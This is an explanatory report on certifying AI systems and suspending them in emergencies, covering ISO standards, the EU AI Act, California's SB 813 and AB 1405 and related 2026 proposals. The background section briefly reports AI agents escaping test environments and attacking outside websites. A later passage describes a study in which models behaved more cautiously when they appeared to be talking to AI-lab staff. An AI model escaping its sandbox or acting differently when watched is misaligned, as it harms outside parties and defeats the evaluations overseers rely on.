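# Third-party certification and emergency suspension of deployed AI systems

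## What AI certification and emergency suspension are

Third-party certification and emergency suspension are two ways to govern AI systems that are on the market or about to enter it. In certification, an independent body checks a product, system or organisation against stated requirements and confirms in writing that it meets them. In an emergency suspension, an authority or the developer temporarily stops the supply or use of a system because waiting for a full investigation would be too dangerous. Both have a long history in fields such as electrical goods, food and aviation, but are new in AI. As of early December 2026, most independent checks on the developers of the most capable models are voluntary or not yet in force.

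### The certification chain

Certification involves a chain of organisations that starts with a standard-setter, which writes the requirements, and ends with a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the standards that certifiers use, including ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI work. They also publish the field's vocabulary. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", which covers anything from one laboratory test to a full certificate.

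An accreditor then checks the certifiers. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, who both work at the German accreditation body DAkkS, describes this job. An accreditor examines whether a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, and in Europe it does so with authority from the government. The purpose is partly commercial, because a firm need not pay for the same assessment again in each country where accreditors apply the same rules. California's variant is SB 813, a law under which the state designates expert AI auditors as "independent verification organisations".

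The certifier itself selects what to examine, gathers facts by testing, inspection or audit, reviews whether those facts are sufficient, decides whether the requirements are met, and issues a statement, called a certificate. A certificate can cover a product, such as a particular AI system, or a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its processes. A firm can hold a management-system certificate without anyone having certified how its model behaves.

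The final party is whoever relies on the certificate to avoid repeating the tests, such as a hospital choosing software, an insurer setting a premium, or a regulator deciding what may go on sale. ISO cautions that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, so a buyer harmed by a certified product has to look for a remedy in a contract or a statute.

Kuch and Kirmes consider most of this chain ready for AI. They see the main gaps near its start, in the standards and the certification schemes that apply them. If no standard defines how much bias in a dataset is too much, or what makes a model "robust", two competent certifiers can examine the same system and reach different conclusions. Accreditation cannot resolve this, because the accreditor has no definite criteria to hold the certifiers to.

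### Who assesses, and what the assessment leads to

ISO sorts assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is the provider's own. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a large customer or a regulator who acts for consumers. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

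If a firm hires an outside consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, ISO counts the assessment as first-party. The distinction between first-party and third-party assessment matters in EU law. Kuch and Kirmes explain that under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system either declares conformity itself or goes to a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state. Where the law requires a notified body, the provider may put the CE mark on its system only after a positive assessment.

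People often use "evaluation", "audit", "certification" and "licensing" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

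Suppose a hypothetical chatbot might help people write malicious software. An evaluator sends it 1,000 requests for such help and counts 12 harmful answers. An auditor checks whether the developer runs that test before every release, as its published policy promises, and what it does with the results. A certifier compares the findings with a standard that allows no more than 20 harmful answers in 1,000, and issues a certificate. A licensing authority forbids release without its permission.

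*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, treats independent evaluation as a precondition for certification, and licensing as certification that is mandatory before release. The agency thought a voluntary scheme could help buyers choose products if it were rigorous and independent enough. Commenters disagreed sharply about licensing. Some, including OpenAI, supported licences for the most capable future models. Others feared that licences would shield large companies from new competitors, and one pointed out that having to ask permission could also delay fixing errors in products already in use.

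### Four ways to stop a product

The terms for stopping a product are also easy to confuse, and an ordinary product shows the differences more clearly than software does. In June 2025 Romoss and Anker, two Chinese makers of power banks (portable phone chargers), found that some of their products could catch fire. *Chinese Power Bank Giant Romoss Halts Production for Six Months* (Liu, 2025) traces the problem to a battery cell supplier, Apex Wuxi, which temporarily lost its certificate on 10 June over altered separators, the thin layers that keep a cell's electrodes apart. A subcontractor had reportedly substituted the separator material without approval, according to TechNode's *Over one million power banks recalled in China over safety issues* (2025). Between 16 and 20 June the two companies recalled more than 1.2 million units. In July the Chinese market regulator suspended the certificates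 of all Romoss power banks, and the brand's products disappeared from the major online shops, according to TechNode's *Romoss suspends production for six months* (2025).

The EU regulation on market surveillance distinguishes withdrawal from recall by where the product is (European Union, 2024). "Withdrawal" covers measures that keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" covers measures to get back a product that the end user already has. The table also includes the two kinds of suspension and an equivalent for an AI model that customers use over the internet.

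| Measure | What it does | In the power-bank case | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate suspension | Takes away the certificate for a time | Apex Wuxi in June, Romoss in July | The certifier puts the model's certificate on hold |
| Market suspension | Stops supply or use for a time | Followed from the loss of a mandatory certificate | An authority orders the developer to switch off access while it investigates |
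| Withdrawal | Keeps stock from reaching new buyers | Romoss products left the online shops | The developer stops offering the model to new customers |
| Recall | Takes back or disables what users already have | More than 1.2 million units | The developer disables the model for existing customers |

In China the certificate is compulsory for the products it covers, so losing it meant losing access to the market. Most AI certificates are voluntary, and a developer can keep selling a system while its certificate is suspended. An authority that wants the system off the market therefore needs a separate legal power or the developer's cooperation.

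The aviation regulator's response is an example of relying on a certificate. On 26 June it banned passengers from carrying power banks that lacked the compulsory mark or belonged to a recalled batch. Airport staff cannot open a battery to inspect its separators, so they rely on the mark and model number.

Unlike a battery maker, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can disable it for every customer within minutes, so withdrawal and recall become nearly the same act. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy and a full recall is impossible. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, is a case to learn from.

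### Why a regime may want both

Certification addresses buyers' lack of reliable information about safety. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems whose developers promise the same level of safety. One developer has spent heavily on testing and charges more to cover it, while the other has only copied the promise. If the hospital cannot tell them apart, it takes the cheaper system and the careful developer loses the sale. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in the market for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) wherever outsiders have no credible way to check safety claims. They argue that publishing more information helps only in part, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

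A certificate breaks this pattern only if it is harder for the careless developer to get than for the careful one. If anyone can buy one, the hospital is no better off than before, and perhaps worse off, because it may have stopped asking questions.

Suspension addresses dangers that appear only after release. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and customers find new uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Tests may also miss some behaviour altogether. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model appeared to be talking to. Models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, so the experiment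 does not discredit testing, but it gives a reason not to treat a good result before release as conclusive.

Certification and emergency suspension complement each other. An authority can suspend a system only once somebody has noticed a danger, which is too late for irreversible harm. A certifier can assess the system before release, but must do so before anyone has seen it in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, therefore recommends that systems posing widespread and hard-to-reverse risks be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and that the ability to roll them back or shut them down be kept.

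Certification and emergency suspension can also support each other. An official deciding within hours whether to suspend a system needs to know what it is, who depends on it and how it performed in tests, and a certifier's file should contain much of that. A developer has more reason to meet the conditions of its certificate if breaking them could get its system suspended from the market.

Running two regimes is expensive, however, and mistakenly suspending a system harms the customers who depend on it. Many governments would also be starting from very little. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Without such arrangements, an authority may not learn in time that a system needs to be suspended.

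### The background in 2026

Interest in certification and emergency suspension rose sharply in 2026 after a series of test incidents. AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and attacked outside websites and companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories, asked all frontier companies to take in outside evaluators who keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The same day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom,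 told state agencies to draft recommendations on outside evaluators, independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Newsom had already signed two laws that year on standards for outside monitors, but neither requires developers to use one, according to CalMatters.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects the step to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Researchers soon objected to the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and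 that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These terms narrow what the assessors can discover, but they do not by themselves make the work a first-party assessment in ISO's sense, because choosing interviewees does not amount to dictating the findings. The arrangement is also not certification, because the assessors are not measuring OpenAI against an agreed standard that it could pass or fail.

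### Two imaginary firms

The same rule can burden companies very differently. For example, a hypothetical start-up has $2 million in yearly revenue, all of it from a tool that sorts job applications. It built the tool on a frontier model trained by a hypothetical large developer, which sells access to the model and has $2 billion in yearly revenue.

If an assessment costs each of them $200,000 (an illustrative figure), the start-up pays 10 per cent of its yearly revenue and the large developer pays 0.01 per cent. By contrast, a suspension that stopped sales for thirty days would cost either firm about 8 per cent of a year's revenue, roughly $164,000 for the start-up and $164 million for the large developer if all its income came from the suspended model. The start-up can also be affected through no fault of its own, because its tool for sorting job applications stops working when an authority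 suspends the large developer's model.

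## Choosing what to certify and against which standard

Before a certifier can begin, someone has to choose what the certificate will cover and which requirements the certifier will apply. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describes firms as unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check compliance.

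A certificate can cover an organisation, a developer's own safety framework, a model, or a system in a particular use. A hypothetical product shows why the choice matters. A start-up has used a large developer's frontier model to build a customer-service agent for a phone company. The agent can look up a customer's account and pay refunds of up to $200. It has a fault that lets some callers get refunds they are not owed by claiming that a supervisor has already approved the payment.

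### The organisation

A firm that wants a certificate for how it manages its AI work can use ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) calls it the first management-system standard for AI. To meet it, a firm must adopt a policy for its AI work, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, monitor how they perform, and correct what goes wrong. The certifier checks that these arrangements exist and that staff follow them. The standard sets no maximum error rate and contains no test that a model must pass.

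The start-up could therefore hold the certificate while its agent keeps paying wrong refunds. Suppose its staff list false claims of approval as a risk, test for them, and find that 3 conversations in 1,000 end in a wrong refund (an illustrative figure). A manager accepts the loss in writing and sets a review date. An auditor would find that the firm had identified, measured and reviewed the risk, which is what the standard requires. The firm decides whether 3 in 1,000 is tolerable. It also decides which activities the management system includes, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the team that built the agent.

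*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten governance instruments using public documents. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance and for coverage of a system's life cycle, but "none" for impact. In the researchers' view, a system can satisfy every requirement of the standard without measurably benefiting anyone who uses it. The ratings are their judgements, but the one for impact follows from the design of any management-system standard. A certificate of this kind gives a buyer some reason to expect that the firm will notice faults and deal with them, but it doesn't show how many faults the product has today.

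### The developer's safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. A certifier could confirm that the developer had kept these promises, but this would not show that the promises were sufficient, because the developer wrote them and can rewrite them.

Certifying frameworks in this way could even reward vagueness. A developer would find it easier to get a certificate by promising to "consider appropriate safeguards", which it can hardly fail to do, than by promising to run a named test before every release and hold back any model that fails. Everyone could see if it broke the more specific promise.

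California is still only planning a scheme of this kind. Connecticut has taken a different approach with HB 5222, a law signed in June. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, it creates a pilot programme in which independent verification organisations assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives that the state defines. This prevents developers from setting the objectives they are assessed against, but the state then has the difficult job of writing them.

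A certificate that the large developer follows its framework would be of little use to the phone company. If the framework covered weapons and cyberattacks, the developer could keep every promise in it without anyone having checked how the AI system handles refunds.

### The model

A certifier that examines a model can state that the model achieved certain results on certain tests. Some of the standards for this already exist, but they are narrow. Agarwal and Nene list ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine-learning models classify things, ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks, and IEEE 3129, on the robustness of image-recognition services. Large language models have benchmarks such as Stanford University's HELM Safety, but the reader must decide whether a benchmark score is good enough.

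India has a government scheme for one measurable property, fairness. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the country's Department of Telecommunications, published TEC 57050:2023, a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, and the standard also covers certification. Agarwal works for the same department, so he is not a detached observer, but he and Nene explain clearly that such a scheme needs a standard that defines fairness, a procedure for assessing it, and suitable tools and metrics. India's standard applies to AI systems and not only to bare models, but any certificate based on test results needs the same groundwork. A buyer still could not learn from a good fairness rating whether callers can trick the system.

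The large developer might hold a certificate confirming that its model refuses nearly all requests for malicious software. But the start-up added the refund tool after certification, so the certifier never examined the combination that causes the losses. The model's tendency to accept callers' claims does little damage in a chatbot that can only talk, but it costs money once the model can make payments.

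### The system in a particular use

Here the certifier examines the finished product together with its tools, its users and the people who supervise it. The certifier can then state that the agent met the requirements for answering a phone company's customers and paying refunds of up to $200. If a bank adopts the same agent to handle loan enquiries, the certificate does not cover that use.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires a narrow check of this type, covering one use (employment decisions) and one property (bias). Faveri and colleagues explain that employers may not use an automated tool for these decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year.

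Private schemes have a broader scope. IEEE, an engineering association, runs a product certification programme called CertifAIEd. The Swiss Digital Initiative developed the Digital Trust Label, a mark for consumers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments and rated only the Digital Trust Label "strong" as a signal to the market.

To test the refund agent, an assessor could pose as a customer in 10,000 conversations, claim in each that a supervisor had approved a payment, and count the wrong refunds. Only this one of the four certificates would directly address the phone company's problem, and only if the scheme included such a test. Firms would also have to obtain it most often, because every new combination of model, tools and use needs its own assessment.

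### The two EU routes for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, and it mostly identifies them by their use. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the relevant article and recitals, describes two groups of these systems. The first is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or is itself such a product, where the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics, education, recruitment and credit scoring. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

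The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who must assess each kind of system. The last row of the table reflects a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
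| Biometric system where such standards do not exist and the Commission has issued no substitute, or where the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Any other use listed in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added |

Internal control is a first-party assessment, in which a provider assesses its own system. The provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies the system's design and development process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

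A notified body examines the same material with more independence, following the steps on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It assesses the quality management system and then the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary and every other reasonable means has failed. It then issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

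Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can go to a notified body, so a high-risk tool that rejects job applicants or scores borrowers needs no outside assessment. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The amended law makes clear that a manufacturer of a regulated product need not go to a notified body merely because the product contains AI. If the law governing the product lets the manufacturer skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, it can still do so, provided it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications (a substitute the Commission can issue) that cover all the AI requirements.

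The rules that apply to the phone company's agent depend on what it is used for, even though the refund fault is the same in every case. If the agent only answers billing questions and pays refunds, it is not on the high-risk list, so neither route applies. If the company also lets it judge whether callers are creditworthy enough for a phone contract, the start-up must carry out internal control. If the agent infers callers' emotions from their voices, it becomes a biometric system and may need a notified body.

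### European standards and the delay

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

The standards for the AI Act came late. In October 2025 the two responsible organisations, CEN and CENELEC, decided to publish AI standards without a formal vote if the earlier consultation of their members had gone well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. As a result, comments from the consultation can't be addressed until the next version of each standard.

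The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC announced it on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists its adoption date as 12 July and its entry into force as 14 October.

EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a provider organises its work, not how good its system has to be. The Act's requirements for the system itself, such as data quality, accuracy and robustness, need separate standards. This especially matters for biometric systems, whose providers can choose internal control only if they have applied standards or common specifications for those requirements. A provider of biometric systems that has applied only EN 18286 still needs a notified body.

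The EU responded to the delay by postponing the duties. The start date for duties covering the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the amending regulation, the EU attributes the postponement to the late standards and to member states' slow progress in setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements.

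The new dates also affect systems already in use. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep supplying the same type and model afterwards without further certification, unless the design changes significantly, in which case the full set of duties applies. This gives providers a reason to launch early and to keep an old design even when a safer one is available.

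### What to require

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both consist of process requirements, which specify the work a firm must do. For the refund agent, a process requirement might be to test for false claims of approval before every release. A certifier could instead set a limit on test results, such as no more than 5 wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call such results "outputs" and distinguish them from "outcomes", the effects on people once a system is in use. An outcome requirement might be that customers receive the refunds they are owed more often than before the company introduced the agent.

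Process requirements are the easiest of these to write, and they still work when the model changes because the firm can repeat the same steps for the new version. Output requirements need an agreed test and a limit. Outcome requirements come closest to what a buyer wants to know, but nobody can check them until the agent has served real customers, and even then an improvement may have another cause, such as simpler bills.

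The standard-setter also has to choose between a single pass mark and several tiers. A pass mark suits a legal decision about whether a product may go on sale, and a notified body either issues its certificate or refuses. But under a pass mark, a firm gains nothing by exceeding the minimum.

Tiered certification gives a developer a reason to keep improving after its system first qualifies. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, has four levels and gives partial credit for criteria such as energy, water and materials, so a building can earn a certificate without excelling at everything. Partial credit is risky for safety. Suppose an agent scores 95 for transparency, 90 for accuracy, 85 for fairness and 30 for resistance to manipulation. Its average is a respectable 75, but any determined caller can manipulate the agent into handing over money. A tiered scheme for AI would need a minimum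 score for each serious danger as well as an overall rating.

Tiers can also rank the strength of the evidence instead of the quality of the product. Evidence rankings in medicine, for example, place randomised trials above expert opinion. Under such a system, a new AI system might start in a low tier because it has little history, even if its test results are excellent.

### The proposal for tiered certification

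*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, combines these ideas. It proposes a certificate for deployed systems, issued by bodies with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible firms already produce, including evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence that the system benefits the people it affects. The scheme's managers would revise the thresholds as measurement improved, and results would follow a common format so that buyers could compare products.

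An obvious objection is that there is no settled measure of safety to certify against. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider a related objection, that certification needs measuring tools which firms do not yet have. They reply that frontier developers already hold much of the evidence, and that the remaining task is to standardise it and have outsiders verify it. This is a fair answer to the concern that firms would have to start from nothing, but it does not tell a certifier which results are good enough.

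The refund agent shows how hard that is even for a simple fault. If it handles a million conversations a month and 3 in 1,000 end in a wrong refund averaging $40 (all illustrative figures), the company loses $120,000 a month, which it might accept if the agent saves it more than that in staff costs. If the agent instead revealed a customer's home address to a stranger at the same rate, it would expose 3,000 people a month, some of them perhaps hiding from a violent former partner, and hardly anyone would accept that. A certifier cannot derive the right limit from the test, so somebody has to set it for each kind of harm and each use.

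The higher tiers are harder to certify because they depend on measures of benefit, and according to the proposal, no mature and widely adopted set of such measures exists. People may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. The phone company may value shorter calls, while its customers would rather speak to a person. Under the proposal, the affected communities would help decide, which seems right but would make certification slower.

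Europe's experience makes less convincing the argument, also from Papakonstantinou and colleagues, that voluntary certification can give buyers a usable signal while legislation catches up. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its high-risk duties were delayed, partly because standards weren't ready. Voluntary certifiers need standards too, and have no special way of getting them sooner. The shortage extends beyond Europe. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in safety evaluation and verification than in institutions, and it called for evaluation evidence that others can compare and review.

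The lowest tier could still start sooner if its certificates reported specific results and did not claim that a system was "safe" or "trustworthy". For the refund agent, the certifier would name the version, the $200 limit and the test, and state that 30 of 10,000 attempts to obtain a false refund succeeded. The phone company could use this to estimate what the fault might cost. A small shop buying the same agent would find the figure harder to interpret and would probably prefer a simple grade.

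## Approving the certifiers and keeping them independent

In the refund example, a certifier reported that 30 of 10,000 attempts to obtain a false refund had succeeded. The phone company cannot easily repeat the test, so it has to trust that the certifier knew how to run it, counted correctly and did not soften the result to keep a client. An approval scheme gives the company grounds for that trust by setting conditions for becoming a certifier and removing certifiers that stop meeting them.

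Such schemes are scarce in AI. When California's legislature considered AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups objected that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, keep information confidential and face consequences for poor work. Legislators had dropped audit requirements from several bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. The committee's analysts concluded that these attempts to require audits had failed mainly because California had no rules on who may conduct them.

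A legislature can hardly make developers hire auditors who do not exist, but few people will set up an audit firm that nobody has to hire. California decided to address the supply of auditors first.

### Becoming an IVO under SB 813

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs California's Government Operations Agency to write the rules for designating independent verification organisations, or IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

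An independent verification organization (IVO) must describe its qualifications in its application, show how it meets the agency's published criteria, and include documents that let the agency check its claims. It must also name the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. Letting each IVO choose its own methods allows a good evaluator to use ones that no standard yet describes, but it also makes the results of different IVOs harder to compare. An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write common standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. Under the final law, the agency considers existing standards and convenes working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

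To judge competence, the agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, choose suitable measures and call on enough technical experts. The law prescribes no examination, but the agency could also test applicants on a model with known faults. If one applicant found 17 of 20 planted faults and another found 6, the agency would learn more than it could from their lists of qualifications.

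An IVO may take payment from the firm it assesses at reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result. For example, it could accept a flat fee of $200,000, but not $150,000 plus another $50,000 for a favourable report. The agency must also consider whether the IVO depends on the firm in its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of the firm's control. It is unclear whether that last condition would rule out terms like OpenAI's, which give the developer a say in who the assessors are and whom they may interview.

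The law sets no expiry date on the agency's designation of an IVO. An early version of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), limited designation to renewable three-year periods.

The IVO reports to the agency and the legislature each year, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. It summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its application details, its governance and the funding that bears on its independence. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. But it does not have to list its clients or the results of its assessments. If one IVO found serious faults in none of 40 systems and another found them in 15 of 40, the required contents of their annual reports would not show the difference. That difference would be a good reason to investigate whether the first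 IVO was lenient, though its clients may have been more careful.

An IVO can also lose its status, temporarily or permanently. The agency must write the procedure and take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The law does not settle what happens to reports the IVO has already issued, which matters to any buyer who relied on one.

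### What designation changes

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a voluntary framework. The scheme takes effect on 1 January 2027. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the California laws as a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits".

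The law does affect what happens in court. Suppose the refund agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, who attacks her, and she sues the start-up. An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the customer would have had to produce evidence to overcome it. Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the scheme is relevant but not conclusive, so the court weighs it with the other evidence.

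This makes an IVO's report less valuable to a developer, so fewer developers may pay for one. It also gives developers less reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because a lenient report no longer comes with a legal advantage.

### A register for auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, covers a different activity. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" audit will have to join a public register. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with California law.

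An auditor registers by supplying its business details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The law doesn't require auditors to pass a competence test to register, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone listed.

The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous twelve months, had material responsibility for its subject while employed by the audited firm. The report must state what the auditor could not examine and where the evidence had gaps.

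The ban on auditing one's own work could affect some organisations now working with OpenAI. ITPro reports that Goodfire researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and that their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. If Goodfire's advice shapes how OpenAI trains a model, Goodfire might not be allowed to carry out a covered audit of that model.

The legislature weakened one rule before it passed the bill. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited firm for twelve months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could negotiate a job with the developer and start work there within days of finishing. An auditor who hopes for that job has a reason to please the developer, even if nobody discusses it until the audit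 is over.

Enforcement relies on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may investigate once it has a report. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the independence requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

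### Faster deadlines and a proposed licence

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out sooner. The table compares the statutory dates with those in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Application rules and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Opening of the auditor register | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
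| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order brings forward the agency's duties but not the ban, so for thirteen months registration will be optional for auditors. IVOs must also report annually to the legislature, but even if the agency designated one on 1 May 2027, its first report would arrive no sooner than May 2028.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and the state published them on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters reports that California would license IVOs, could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise,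 and would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

Licensing would make losing approval more serious for an IVO. Developers do not currently have to look for a designation, so an IVO that loses it loses only a title. If developers had to hire a licensed IVO, one that lost its licence would lose its business. That would make the agency's decisions more contentious, as would the risk of leaving developers without anyone to carry out a compulsory assessment.

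None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Europe, Illinois and Washington

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a more developed procedure for notified bodies. A certifier applies to the notifying authority in its member state and shows that it has the necessary staff, procedures and liability insurance. It must be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors, and it may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its role. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the certifier has an accreditation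 certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence.

Under the Act, if the authority withdraws a notified body's designation, certificates that the body issued properly can generally stay valid for nine months, as long as an authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility. SB 813 needs a similar provision, especially if California turns designation into a licence.

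ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditor can use it to check a body that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard covers a certifier's ability to audit an organisation, so meeting it does not show that the certifier can test a frontier model.

Illinois has gone further than California in requiring audits. SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026, requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, and its report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer publishes a summary. However, the analysis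 mentions no licence or register for the auditors. They are to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist for AI.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June, would require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to audit them twice a year. A federal centre would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences.

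The White House accord sets much looser requirements for auditors. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed it in September and met officials again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement on the meeting. The companies promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditor may start work a month before the standards are ready. The companies write those standards themselves, and the reported commitments do not specify what qualifications an auditor needs.

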